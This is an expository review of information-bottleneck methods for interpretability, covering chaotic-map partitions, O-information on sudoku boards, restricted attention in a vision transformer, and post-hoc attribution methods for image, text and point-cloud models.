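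The shift map shows why the reference state matters. If the first state is 0.d₁d₂d₃… in binary, the third is 0.d₃d₄d₅…. An instrument that divides the line into two halves reads the first digit of each state. Over the first three states it obtains d₁, d₂ and d₃, which are three bits about the first state, but only d₃ concerns the third. An instrument that divides the line into eight strips, labelled alternately 0 and 1, reads the third digit of each state. It obtains d₃, d₄ and d₅, which are three bits about the third state. In the long run, both instruments yield exactly one bit per step.

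Halving the speed of the sweep led to versions shifted further forwards and backwards in time, probably because the encoder had time to learn more intricate borders. As with the striped pictures, the loss doesn't penalize these borders, so it differs little between versions. Murphy and Bassett found that training tended to settle on versions whose symbols were easy to combine afterwards.

The same ambiguity appears with a different method. In *From template analysis to generating partitions II*, Plumecoq and Lefranc built partitions for a laser model from how its periodic orbits wind around one another. Six simple starting points led to four different partitions, all shifted versions of each other. When they encoded ten million steps with two of these partitions and shifted one of the resulting strings by one place, fewer than 0.02% of the symbols differed.

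A decomposition can therefore be reliable in what it preserves even though its categories depend partly on chance in training. Someone who saw only one Ikeda colouring might read a physical meaning into its border that a second run with another reference state would contradict. For chaotic maps, shifting one string and comparing it with the other shows whether two colourings are equivalent. Nobody has an equally simple test for two different allocations of information among the columns of a table.

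One could also add a rule for choosing among equivalent answers. In *Information Anatomy on Partition Space*, Jackson, Semaan and colleagues point out that the entropy rate is the same for every generating partition, but that other quantities depend strongly on which one is chosen. They divided each reading's new information into a part that affects future readings and a part that doesn't. Among the partitions they tried on the logistic map and the similar tent map, the coarsest generating one gave extreme values of both parts. A rule based on these extremes would favour the plain cut at 0.5 over the network's more elaborate colouring.

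### Sixteen squares and no separate output

In their sudoku study, Murphy and colleagues examine what a partial description of every part of a system reveals about how the whole fits together. Training looks for messages that describe the parts and are related to one another in some extreme way, since there is no outcome to predict.

A small sudoku board has four rows and four columns. Each square contains a digit from 1 to 4, and no digit may appear twice in a row, column or two-by-two quadrant. There are about four billion ways to fill 16 squares with four digits, but only 288 obey the rules. If all 288 are equally likely, each square has an entropy of 2 bits. The entropies of the 16 squares sum to 32 bits, but the entropy of the whole board is only 8.17 bits.

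To measure how the squares share this information, Murphy and colleagues used the O-information, which Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced in its present form. It is the difference between two quantities:

$$\Omega = \underbrace{\Big[\sum_i H(X_i) - H(X)\Big]}_{\text{total correlation}} - \underbrace{\Big[H(X) - \sum_i H(X_i\,|\,\text{all others})\Big]}_{\text{binding entropy}}.$$

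The total correlation is the overlap that the distributed loss counts more than once. The binding entropy is the uncertainty that the system's parts share, excluding what is unique to any one part. Ω is positive when redundancy dominates, negative when synergy dominates, and always zero for two variables.

| System | Total correlation (bits) | Binding entropy (bits) | Ω (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
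| Three copies of one fair bit | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Two fair bits and their XOR | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| One complete row of the sudoku board | 3.42 | 4.58 | −1.17 |
| The complete board | 23.83 | 8.17 | +15.66 |

In a single row, working out one square requires the other three, so synergy dominates. On the complete board, each square can also be worked out from its column or its quadrant, and these overlapping rules make the board highly redundant.

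The O-information is a single number, so it hides detail. The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) describes it as giving up the fine structure of partial information decomposition to scale to larger systems. For 16 squares, it requires only 33 entropies. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) adds that a value near zero can mean either that there is no synergy or redundancy, or that the two cancel out. For example, three copies of a bit alongside an unrelated XOR gate would have an O-information of zero.

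Murphy and colleagues applied the measure to the messages about the squares. They held the total information at a chosen target and trained the messages to make Ω as high or as low as possible. This requires reducing some of the information terms, and minimizing a lower bound doesn't reliably reduce them, because the bound may fall while the information stays the same. For those terms, they trained extra networks to find as much information as possible and trained the messages to reduce the amount found.

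### Hardening the messages into groups of digits

The trained messages were soft, so Murphy and colleagues hardened them with a further round of gradient descent on the clouds of messages. This drove the Bhattacharyya coefficient of every pair of digits to 0 (separate groups) or 1 (the same group). The procedure does not fix the number of groups in each square, whereas the design of the chaos experiment allowed exactly two symbols.

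Four digits can form groups in 15 ways, from all together to all separate. A board with 16 squares therefore has 15¹⁶ possible hard descriptions, more than 10¹⁸.

Hardening can move the total information away from its target, because a hard message about a square can carry only 0, 0.81, 1, 1.5 or 2 bits. Sometimes the soft message also gives little indication of where to draw the borders. For example, the evenly soft one-bit message described earlier, in which all four values overlap equally, is no closer to one pair of groups than to another. A hardened description is easiest to trust when the soft coefficients were already near 0 or 1.

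### Why only some of the groupings are easy to read

The most redundant descriptions gave the same partial information about every square. The simplest of these separated one digit from the other three and used 0.8 bits per square, while the most detailed distinguished all four digits.

If the digit is 1, the simplest description is a map of where the 1s are. It uses 13 bits summed over the squares, but the 1s can be arranged in only 16 ways, all equally likely, so the map as a whole contains 4 bits. Its O-information is about +5 bits. The map is easy to grasp at once because one sentence covers every square and any row, column or quadrant illustrates the rule.

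The synergistic descriptions were much harder to follow. One used exactly one bit about each of several squares, spread over a row and a quadrant, with the bit chosen in three different ways. A hard message carries exactly one bit only if it splits the digits into two pairs, so the three ways must be {1,2} against {3,4}, {1,3} against {2,4}, and {1,4} against {2,3}. The most synergistic description was an intricate pattern of partial messages, symmetric across the diagonal, which Murphy and colleagues do not summarize in words.

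These descriptions are hard to read because they group the digits differently from square to square. No single statement covers them, and a few squares viewed on their own may show no pattern. Synergy alone doesn't make a relationship unreadable, since a complete row of the board is also synergistic and its rule is easy to state. Hardening turned the messages into categories in both cases, but only the redundant ones had an obvious name.

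### A million random descriptions

There are 10¹⁸ hard descriptions, too many to check, so Murphy and colleagues drew a million at random within two ranges of total information. The O-information of the trained descriptions was several standard deviations from the average for the random ones.

This shows that training does far better than random sampling, which is a weak baseline. A random description almost never treats all 16 squares alike, so the sample would miss the map of the 1s, which a person might guess without any search. A stronger baseline would start from a random hard description, change the grouping in one square at a time, and keep each change that moved Ω toward the extreme being sought. Each step has only 224 possible changes, and with 288 boards every score can be computed exactly. As with the points on a sweep's curve, each result shows only that the true extreme is at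 least that far out, which Murphy and colleagues acknowledge.

They also compared the results with descriptions that include or exclude whole squares. The most synergistic of these used six squares, but the trained partial descriptions were more synergistic. In the system of five magnetic spins, partial messages only filled the gaps between subsets of whole spins. A partial message about a two-valued spin is just a noisier version of the full one, whereas a partial message about a square with four possible digits can vary in which digits it distinguishes.

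### Letters

The last system was the statistics of English, taken from word frequencies in Wikipedia. Its components were the four letters of four-letter words, or the four letters in the first or second half of eight-letter words. Descriptions of the first halves were almost entirely synergistic, while four-letter words contained more redundancy.

To name the hardened groups, Murphy and colleagues ranked each combination of groups by its contribution to the total correlation and listed its most common letter sequences. The highest-ranked were four-letter words that begin with "th" and second halves that end in "ed" or "ing". The network received no information about grammar, but English speakers already recognise these patterns, so the groups are easy to label. The evidence is weaker than for sudoku, because after some tuning the team trained each description only once, instead of keeping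 the best of five runs.

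## A vision transformer: restricting what attention passes between image patches

In every case so far, the bottlenecks compressed parts of the data, such as the columns of a table or the squares of a sudoku board. *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, by Kieran Murphy (February 2026), puts them inside an image classifier, where each bottleneck restricts a message passed between regions of a picture. Increasing the penalty on these messages gives a series of models, from the full network to one in which no messages pass between regions.

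### How patches exchange information

A vision transformer cuts an image into squares, called patches, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Murphy used ViT-Tiny, a small standard version. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches. Each patch has a list of 192 numbers, and twelve blocks update these lists in turn. Each block first uses attention to move information between patches, then processes each patch separately with a small network.

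Each block has three attention heads, and each head computes its own update for every patch. The update for patch i is a weighted average,

$$\Delta_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1,$$

where v_j is a summary of patch j, and the weight a_ij grows with how well patch j matches a pattern computed from patch i. The network adds these updates to patch i's list.

After the last block, the network averages the 196 lists and applies a linear classifier to the average. Applying the classifier to each patch's list and then averaging the scores would give the same result, so each patch in effect contributes its own scores. Without attention, those scores can depend only on the patch's own pixels and its position in the image.

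Many vision transformers instead take their answer from an extra list of numbers that collects information from the patches through attention. Without attention, such a network's answer could not depend on the image. Murphy used averaging so that the approximation at the end of the series, where patches exchange no information, would still be meaningful.

### Thirty-six bottlenecks

Murphy placed a bottleneck after each of the 36 heads, just before the network adds the head's update to a patch's list. It works like the earlier ones, except that a decoder turns the noisy message z back into an update. The rest of the transformer stays the same. The loss is

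$$\mathcal{L} = \text{cross-entropy} + \beta \sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{i}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_i|\Delta_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big],$$

where i runs over the patches. The task was to sort photographs into the 100 classes of ImageNet-100, a subset of a much larger collection. As mentioned earlier, Murphy trained a separate model for each value of β.

The largest β was 10, although in the earlier examples the penalty outweighed the benefit of any message once β reached 1. The difference probably comes from how the penalty is totaled. The published formula sums it over patches, but if the training code averages it over all 196, then β = 10 gives a penalty of only about 0.05 per nat.

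### What changes when the bottlenecks are inside the network

Restricting the messages between patches avoids having to divide an image into meaningful components, which was a problem in the earlier work with photographs. It also reveals something about how the inputs are combined, whereas the bottlenecks used for tables showed only what entered the network that combined them. In the transformer, patches combine their information in 36 places before the final average, and Murphy's penalty measures how much information passes between patches at each one.

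The drawback is that a message no longer has a known source. A message about the hour of the day can only contain information about the hour, but a head's update mixes information from many patches before it reaches the bottleneck, and those patches may already hold information from one another. The penalty therefore shows how much information a patch received and through which head, but not which patches the information came from or what it was about.

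The messages are also harder to describe. A distinguishability matrix for the hour has 24 labelled rows, while one for a head would need a row for each of nearly a million patches in the validation images. Finding out what a head's message means therefore takes further experiments.

The horizontal axis of the distributed information plane also has a different meaning. In the earlier cases, a network that used zero bits had no information about the input. Here, zero bits means only that the patches exchanged no information before the final averaging, because the axis does not count the information each patch has about its own pixels or the averaging itself.

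### Nine percentage points from attention

The models without attention classified 69.2% of the validation images correctly, and the unmodified transformers 78.2%. Both figures are averages over three sets of random starting weights, with a spread of 0.3 points. The models with bottlenecks fall between them:

| Model | KL penalty per patch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0 | 69.2% |
| Tight bottlenecks | about 0.1 nats | about 70% to 71% |
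| Looser bottlenecks | about 1 nat | about 72% to 73% |
| Bottlenecks with no penalty (β = 0) | unrestricted | about 77% |
| Unmodified transformer | no bottlenecks | 78.2% |

A tenth of a nat per patch comes to about 28 bits for a whole image, more than the 6.6 bits needed to name one of 100 classes. The penalty applies separately to every patch that receives a message, so sending the same message to fifty patches is penalized fifty times as much as sending it to one.

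Over much of the series, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty. Going from 0.1 to 1 nat per patch added about two points. If each further tenfold increase added the same, matching the accuracy of the β = 0 model would take well over a hundred nats per patch. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows why the accurate models are much harder to read than the restricted ones.

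The shortfall of about a point at β = 0 is larger than the spread between repeated runs, so it is probably real. Even without a penalty, each update passes through an encoder and decoder that the ordinary transformer doesn't have.

Murphy left out two common training techniques that blend or splice images together, because they would distort the content of the patches. These techniques often improve vision transformers, so neither end of the series is the best a network of this size could do. The value of attention might also differ if they were used.

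### From scattered votes to agreement

Murphy also measured how far the patches in an image agreed. If p_c is the fraction of patches whose highest-scoring class is c, then

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

is an effective number of classes. It is 1 when all the patches choose the same class. When half choose one class and two others get a quarter each, it is 2.7.

Without attention, D was often above 50. If each of the 196 patches were assigned one of the 100 classes at random, D would be about 66, so the top predictions of individual patches were not far from random. Averaging over patches still classified more than two-thirds of the images correctly, because weak evidence for the correct class adds up over many patches while errors in different directions partly cancel.

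The patches without attention also gave more extreme scores than those in the ordinary transformer. Loosening the bottlenecks moved both measures smoothly towards the ordinary transformer's values. It therefore changes how the network reaches an answer as well as how often the answer is right, and a plot of accuracy would show only the second change.

### Comparing the probabilities image by image

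To test fidelity, Murphy compared each model's output probabilities with those of the models at both ends of the series. The two end models give similar probabilities for most images, so most images reveal little about what attention does.

Murphy therefore looked more closely at the tenth of images on which the models at the two ends of the series differed most, and picked examples from that group at random, which is better than choosing striking pictures by hand. The two models must give different answers on at least 9% of images anyway, because their accuracies differ by that much.

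The comparison lacks a baseline for chance. By the rule that Lockfisch and colleagues cite, two well-calibrated copies of the unmodified transformer, each with an error rate of 22%, should disagree on about 22% of images. The predictions for some images in Murphy's top tenth may therefore differ because of random starting weights rather than attention. Murphy trained three copies of the model at each end, so it would be easy to select only the images on which all three copies without attention disagree with all three copies with it.

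### The first head to carry information

As β increases, most heads stop passing any useful information. Murphy counted a head as active if its penalty exceeded 0.01 nats, a very low threshold, for at least one patch in the validation images. All 36 heads were active at β = 0.01, 14 at β = 1, four at β = 4 and only one at β = 10.

The last remaining head, labelled 11.0, is in the final block (numbering starts at 0), so the first eleven blocks process each patch separately. The head then sends each patch a message, the final block refines each patch once more, and the model combines the patches' votes. Most patches receive the same uninformative message, and 99% receive one that carries less than half a nat of information.

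The message also uses only one coordinate, so it is in effect a single positive or negative number. Murphy looked at the patches with the strongest positive and negative messages and noticed that those with negative messages tended to belong to repeated patterns. The head seemed to mark a patch when similar patches appeared elsewhere in the image.

To test this, Murphy took 1,024 images, chose a random patch in each, and pasted 4, 16 or 64 copies of it elsewhere in the same image. Adding more copies moved the message to the original patch further in the negative direction. The head's attention weights were concentrated on the copies. One of the four heads in the β = 4 model, also numbered 11.0, responded to pasting in the same systematic way, while another, head 10.0, did not.

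The form of attention suggests how a head could do this. The weights add up to 1, so matching patches take weight away from the others. If each matching patch got ten times the weight of each non-matching one, four matching patches would receive 17% of the total, sixteen 47% and sixty-four 83%. The update would move steadily towards the matching patches' summary as their number grew.

This is fairly strong evidence about what the message responds to, since Murphy changed the images and didn't just look at examples. But 64 pasted patches also cover a third of the picture, which removes other content and adds sharp edges. Head 10.0 didn't respond, so pasting doesn't disturb every head, but pasting 64 unrelated patches would be a better control. If head 11.0 responded much less to those, the repetition would have to be the cause.

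The experiment doesn't show how the network uses the message. Only the last block's separate processing comes between head 11.0 and the vote, so the network could plausibly use the message to adjust the votes of repeated patches. Repetition could indicate uninformative background, such as grass or sky, or an object with a distinctive texture, such as a honeycomb. Setting the message to different values by hand and seeing how the patch's vote changes would distinguish these possibilities. Switching the head off would show which classes depend on it.

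### Comparing heads across models

The single active head might have been an accident of one training run, so Murphy compared it with heads in other models. The comparison uses the shared information I(U;V) introduced earlier for two networks' messages about the same component. Here X is the identity of a patch, and U and V are the messages that two heads send to it. Dividing by a measure of each head's own consistency gives the normalised mutual information,

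$$\mathrm{NMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{I(U;U')\,I(V;V')}},$$

where U and U′ are two independent messages from the same head about the same patch. A value of 0 means that the heads share no information, and 1 means that they treat the patches identically.

The older version of this score, for comparing hard groupings, divides by entropies. Murphy and colleagues replaced them because part of a noisy message's entropy is only noise. For example, a message that reports a fair bit correctly 90% of the time has an entropy of 1 bit, but two independent copies of it agree only 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits. Two heads that behave identically would therefore score 0.32 under the older version, but dividing by I(U;U′) gives them a score of 1. The new score can also compare a head that uses one coordinate with a head that uses many.

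At β = 10, the active heads of all three models had high scores with one another, so the models learned the same first message from different starting weights. The published allocations for bike rentals and hospital patients lack this check across starting weights.

The agreement weakened as the bottlenecks loosened. The closest counterparts of the repetition head were head 11.0 at β = 4 and head 6.0 at β = 1, but their scores were lower than those between the three β = 10 models. Head 10.0 at β = 4 also had a low score, consistent with its lack of response to the pasted copies. When Murphy compared all four active heads at β = 4 with the fourteen at β = 1, few pairs were strongly similar.

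The pasting experiment therefore explains the only head at β = 10 and one of the four heads at β = 4. At β = 1, the explanation relies on the similarity score and covers at most one of the fourteen heads. But the most restricted models gain only a point or two of the nine points of accuracy that attention provides. Murphy acknowledges this wide gap between the models that people can analyse and those that approach the ordinary transformer's accuracy.

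### Larger models and language

ViT-Tiny has fewer than six million weights, and ImageNet-100 has a tenth as many classes as the usual benchmark. Even at this size, Murphy says that training a model for every level of information takes a lot of computation. *Transformers as Communication Systems*, a follow-up presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the experiments to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. It also examines how information is distributed across blocks, heads and patches, but still only in vision transformers trained on ImageNet-100.

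Nobody seems to have published a language model trained with a price on the information from each attention head. The nearest equivalent prices connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every possible connection between two words or word fragments (tokens) a gate that is either open or closed. Training then solves

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of open gates}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{cross-entropy} \le \tau,$$

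where τ is close to the original model's loss. The program adjusts the penalty automatically, so nobody has to search for the right β.

Draye and colleagues avoided training from scratch by starting with trained models. They closed all but 0.22% of the connections in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and all but 0.44% in a model with seven billion weights. The prediction loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in the larger model. On a task that required copying a letter, nine heads accounted for 90% of the restricted GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original.

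These results look much better than the vision transformer's, but a model with very few open connections could still send any amount of information through them. The information penalty limits how much the messages carry, which is why a single head at β = 10 could end up sending one interpretable number.

One could combine the two approaches by starting from an ordinary vision transformer and minimising the information subject to a target loss. This would directly measure how much communication a network needs to keep its accuracy, with one training run per target and no training from scratch.

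Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted a language model more severely by forcing most of its weights to zero. They could then trace some simple behaviours in Python code through a handful of connections. But they estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still lists unstable training and difficulty in scaling up as the main limitations of this approach. It compares five methods of designing networks to be interpretable, but doesn't include information bottlenecks.

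### Does the unrestricted network contain the same mechanism?

Murphy's experiments don't show whether an ordinary vision transformer has a repetition head. The penalty on information changes what is worth learning, and a network without the penalty might spread the same signal over many heads or never compute it. Even within the series, the closest match moved from the twelfth block at β = 4 to the seventh at β = 1.

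The similarity score can't be used to answer the question, because the ordinary transformer adds no noise to its messages. Almost every patch would therefore receive a unique update that identifies it completely. A head in that transformer would score as sharing everything that the repetition head transmits, whether or not repetition influenced it.

Language models provide some evidence that restriction reorganises a network. Draye and colleagues compared the restricted GPT-2 with the original and found that 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same. The significance of this overlap depends on how many heads they selected. Two random sets of ten out of GPT-2's 144 heads would overlap by 7% on average, while two sets of sixty would overlap by 42%. For individual connections, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues conclude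 that the restricted models "do not simply preserve a pruned version of the dense circuit". The circuits differed even though training began with the original model's weights. Murphy's restricted transformers started from scratch, so there is less reason to expect them to resemble the ordinary one.

How researchers compare two models can also change how similar they appear. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained ordinary and weight-restricted versions of a transformer to predict steps in short logical proofs, then extracted the parts of each that were sufficient for the task. The connections in these parts overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. The selected attention heads overlapped much more, but this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu chose at random among heads with equal scores, so much of it came from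 their fixed rule for breaking ties.

A better test is to use the restricted model to predict a mistake and see whether the unrestricted one makes it. Gao and colleagues found that their restricted model tracked nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This implied that a very long list would dilute the signal and lead the model to close too few brackets. The restricted model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The shared mistake would be hard to explain if the models' internal mechanisms had nothing in common, though it doesn't prove that the mechanisms are identical.

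Gao and colleagues also trained a restricted model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' internal states. In the restricted model, they changed a signal for whether text had opened with a single or double quotation mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A second example worked less well, and they describe these results as preliminary.

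A similar test for images would need no noise or new training. Researchers could paste copied patches into images, record how the votes change in the β = 10 model, and check whether the ordinary transformer's votes change in the same direction. Unrelated patches would again serve as the control.

Such images would also test fidelity more severely than the validation set does. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified trained transformers and found that the simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar kinds of data but less closely on new kinds. Sometimes only the original performed well on the new data, and sometimes the simplified version did better. The close agreement between Murphy's models on ordinary photographs could likewise break down on images unlike the training images.

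## Networks already trained: adding bottlenecks afterwards to explain a prediction

Every network described so far was trained with the bottlenecks in place. That doesn't help a hospital that already uses a scan classifier and wants to know why it flagged one patient. A new network trained with bottlenecks on the same scans would be a second classifier, and it might not flag that patient. A post-hoc method keeps the existing network's weights and adds noise inside the network to find out how much information it can remove without changing the prediction.

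### Noise in a frozen network

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed the method for image classifiers. It explains one image at a time.

1. Choose a layer partway through the network, where each feature still belongs to a particular place in the image. Estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature at that layer from ordinary images.
2. For the image in question, replace each feature z with a mixture of signal and noise, z̃ = λz + (1−λ)ε, where ε comes from a Gaussian with the same μ and σ. Each feature has its own λ between 0 and 1.
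3. Start with every λ at 0.993, which adds almost no noise. Then adjust the λs by gradient descent to minimise the cross-entropy for the chosen class plus β times the KL penalty. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Add up the penalty over all the features at each place, and stretch the result to the size of the image.

If s = (z − μ)/σ is the feature's distance from its average, the penalty for one feature in nats is

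$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\lambda^2 s^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 - 1\big] - \ln(1-\lambda).$$

A feature one standard deviation above average contributes 7.2 bits at the starting value of λ, 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5, and nothing at λ = 0, where only noise remains, so the finished map is in bits. In one photograph of monkeys, the map assigned up to 3 bits per pixel to the faces and almost none to a tree. Each map takes ten rounds of adjustment, each using ten noisy copies of the image, for a total of 100 runs of the network.

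Like the earlier KL penalties, these figures are upper bounds. If a region scores zero, the later layers received only noise from it and could still classify the image, so Schulz and colleagues can guarantee that the region isn't necessary for the prediction. But they add that information from the region "might still be used when no noise is added". In a photograph of two dogs, one dog may be enough to classify the image, so the map can leave the other blank even though the ordinary network relies on both, the same problem as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns.

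The noisy network also differs from the original in its confidence. The loss falls as the probability of the chosen class rises, whatever probability the original network gave, so after the adjustment that probability is usually close to 100%. Schulz and colleagues take this to mean that the noise removed only evidence against the class. Even so, if the original network gave the class 60%, the map explains a prediction of nearly 100%.

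### Selecting words, and scoring them inside a language model

In *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained two additional networks without modifying the original one. The explainer takes the whole input and selects a few pieces of it, such as five words of a film review. The approximator receives only those pieces and is trained to reproduce the original network's answer. The loss includes a penalty on how much information the selection carries about the input.

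With five words per review, the approximator agreed with the original sentiment classifier on 74% of reviews. During training, however, it still receives a weak signal from the unselected words, and agreement fell to 66% when the researchers removed those words completely. People who saw only the five words and could answer positive, negative or neutral matched the classifier 45% of the time, compared with 34% to 36% for words chosen by three rival methods.

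Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied Schulz's method to BERT, an early language transformer. They mixed in noise after the ninth of its twelve layers and scored each token by adding up its bits. To check the scores, they deleted the 11% of tokens that scored highest and measured how far the original model's probability for the target class fell. On film reviews, it fell by 0.229 with the bottleneck and 0.090 with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each input while fading the input in from a blank. On news articles, integrated gradients produced the larger fall, 0.036 compared with 0.029 for the bottleneck.

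By the ninth layer, attention has moved information between words, so a high score for "liked" may come partly from the words around it. The deletion test is a useful check because it removes the word itself.

### Vision transformers: which layer to explain

The choice of layer matters for images too. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Schulz's method on each layer in turn. For a photograph of a cannon, the second layer's map highlighted the barrel, while maps from later layers highlighted the top or the bottom of the wheels. No single layer gave the best map for most images. Combining the separate maps improved the scores only for images that the network classified confidently.

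Their own method adds noise at a whole series of layers during the same run. Each patch has a single λ, and every layer in the series uses it:

$$Z_l = \lambda R'_l + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon_l,$$

where R′_l is what layer l computes from the already noisy output of the layer before. A patch that matters at any of these layers therefore has to keep a high λ throughout. Hong and colleagues report more faithful maps than earlier methods gave, and they included a test on FunnyBirds, an artificial dataset where the right answer is known.

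To avoid choosing a separate β for every layer, they penalise only the information at the first noisy layer, arguing that the information passed from one layer to the next can only shrink. This isn't true in general, because a later layer can also pass on details of the noise that an earlier one added. But information about the original features of the image can only shrink, which is enough to support a guarantee about discarded patches.

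### Pictures with captions: a bottleneck without noise

CLIP is a network that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) adapted Schulz's method to CLIP. The adapted method looks for the parts of each input that best predict the other's features, so it needs no labels.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that the random noise in this design makes the map vary from run to run, because the adjustment of λ can settle on many different values. They also object that β strongly affects which parts stand out, with no principle for choosing it. They add that a KL penalty is never negative, so the map can't show that a cat's face counts against the caption "dog".

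Their replacement uses one λ for all the features and lets the noise shrink to nothing, which leaves z̃ = λz. The score for place i adds up the effect of its features on the match S as λ rises from 0 to 1:

$$A_i = \sum_c \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial \tilde z_{ic}}\, z_{ic}\; d\lambda.$$

The table gives the loss of confidence when only the highly scored parts of the image or text remain, so lower is better.

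| Dataset | Image, 2023 method → new method | Text, 2023 method → new method |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 1.12 → 0.94 | 1.71 → 0.27 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.90 | 2.60 → 0.42 |
| Flickr8k | 1.47 → 1.45 | 2.08 → 0.46 |

The improvement for text is large, but a bottleneck probably doesn't produce it. Without noise, λz contains all the information in z whenever λ is above zero, so the method no longer restricts information and its scores are no longer in bits. It reduces to the formula for integrated gradients, applied at an intermediate layer with a baseline of all zeros.

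The new method still depends on its settings. On ImageNet, the text figure is 0.42 with the ninth layer and 2.42 with the sixth. Raising the number of steps in the integral from 5 to 20 should make the scores more exact, but it worsens the text figure on all three datasets (from 0.38 to 0.83 on Flickr8k), so the test evidently measures something other than how accurately the formula is calculated.

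### Point clouds

*InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains networks that recognise objects from points in space, such as those a laser scanner records. It trains an explainer network once, with the classifier frozen, to estimate how much noise each point's features can tolerate. The explainer then scores the points of a new object in a single pass. When a classifier mistook a plant for a flower pot, the high-scoring points were on the pot.

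To compare methods, they removed the 500 highest-scoring of each object's 1,024 points and ran the classifier on the rest. Lower accuracy means the method found points the classifier needed.

| Method | Accuracy after removal | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based scores, 20 rounds | 79.9% | 0.85 |
| InfoCons, one pass | 73.5% | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, 20 rounds | 63.7% | 0.29 |
| LIME3D, 1,000 trial removals | 45.2% | 4.54 |

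LIME3D, which fits a simple model to the effects of many trial removals, scores highest on this measure by a wide margin. Li and colleagues reply that it is slow and that its selections are hard to recognise as parts of an object. They also warn that accuracy may fall because the remaining points no longer resemble a real object. This is a fair objection to LIME3D's lead, but it applies equally to their own method's lead over the gradient-based scores.

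### Finding circuits in language models

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform one task. The usual way to find one is to replace the output of each attention head or connection with its output on an altered sentence, and see whether the answer changes. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses noise instead. Each head in GPT-2 gets a λ, and training adjusts all of them together to keep the output close to the original model's while penalising the information that passes through the heads. The heads with the highest λ form the circuit. A second version gives a λ to every connection between components.

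This design improves on Schulz's in one respect. Its target is the original model's output, so training does not reward the circuit for being more confident than the model. However, it produces a list of components rather than a number of bits for each.

Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit on two tasks that other researchers had already analysed by hand. In the first, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". IBCircuit recovered the known heads better than three other methods did. In the second, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 41. On this task, ACDC, which tests connections one by one, recovered the known circuit better than IBCircuit did. ACDC also kept more of the model's ability when the circuit was small, but the two methods were similar above about 70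 heads. When they selected connections instead of heads, IBCircuit did better on both tasks. IBCircuit also ran on a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, where it kept 30,000 to 70,000 of 2.2 million connections.

On the first task, removing the information penalty made the match to the known circuit slightly worse, while removing the term for matching the model's output made it far worse. The search needs no altered sentences, but the evaluation does, because Bian and colleagues filled in the missing heads with activations from sentences with other names or dates.

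### Removing and inserting regions

Nearly all of this work uses removal tests. The analyst replaces the highest-scoring regions with a constant colour, a few at a time, and records how quickly the original network's probability for the class falls. An insertion test adds the highest-scoring regions first and tracks the rise in probability. A strength of both tests is that they run on the original network, with no bottleneck in it.

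Networks can react strongly to small, meaningless changes, so a method could do well on the removal test by finding fragile regions instead of informative ones. Schulz and colleagues therefore also ran the test removing the lowest-scoring regions first, and used the area between the two curves as the score. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their method scored 0.572 with small tiles and 0.571 with larger ones, while the best rival scored 0.565 and 0.577. The results are nearly tied, and Schulz and colleagues had tuned their own method for this test but left the rivals at their published settings.

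Their method had a much clearer lead in locating objects. Of its highest-scoring pixels, 62% fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object, compared with 47% for the best rival and 17% for random scores. But a classifier may recognise a locomotive by the tracks, which lie outside the box, and a correct map would then score poorly on this test.

The main objection to removal is that a photograph with grey squares in it is unlike the network's training data, so the output is weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary photographs. In an extreme case mentioned by Li and colleagues, a network called PointNet can identify an object as a guitar with 99.2% certainty when all 1,024 points sit at the same position. The bottleneck has the same weakness. At λ = 0.5, a feature keeps only half its normal variance, and because the noise is independent for each feature, two features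 that always agree in real images will disagree.

The best reply is that strange inputs should usually harm a prediction. If most of an image is grey and the network still gives the same answer, the strangeness can't easily explain that, so the test that greys out the lowest-scoring regions is the more convincing of the two. The outline of the remaining region could still reveal the answer if it matches the shape of the object.

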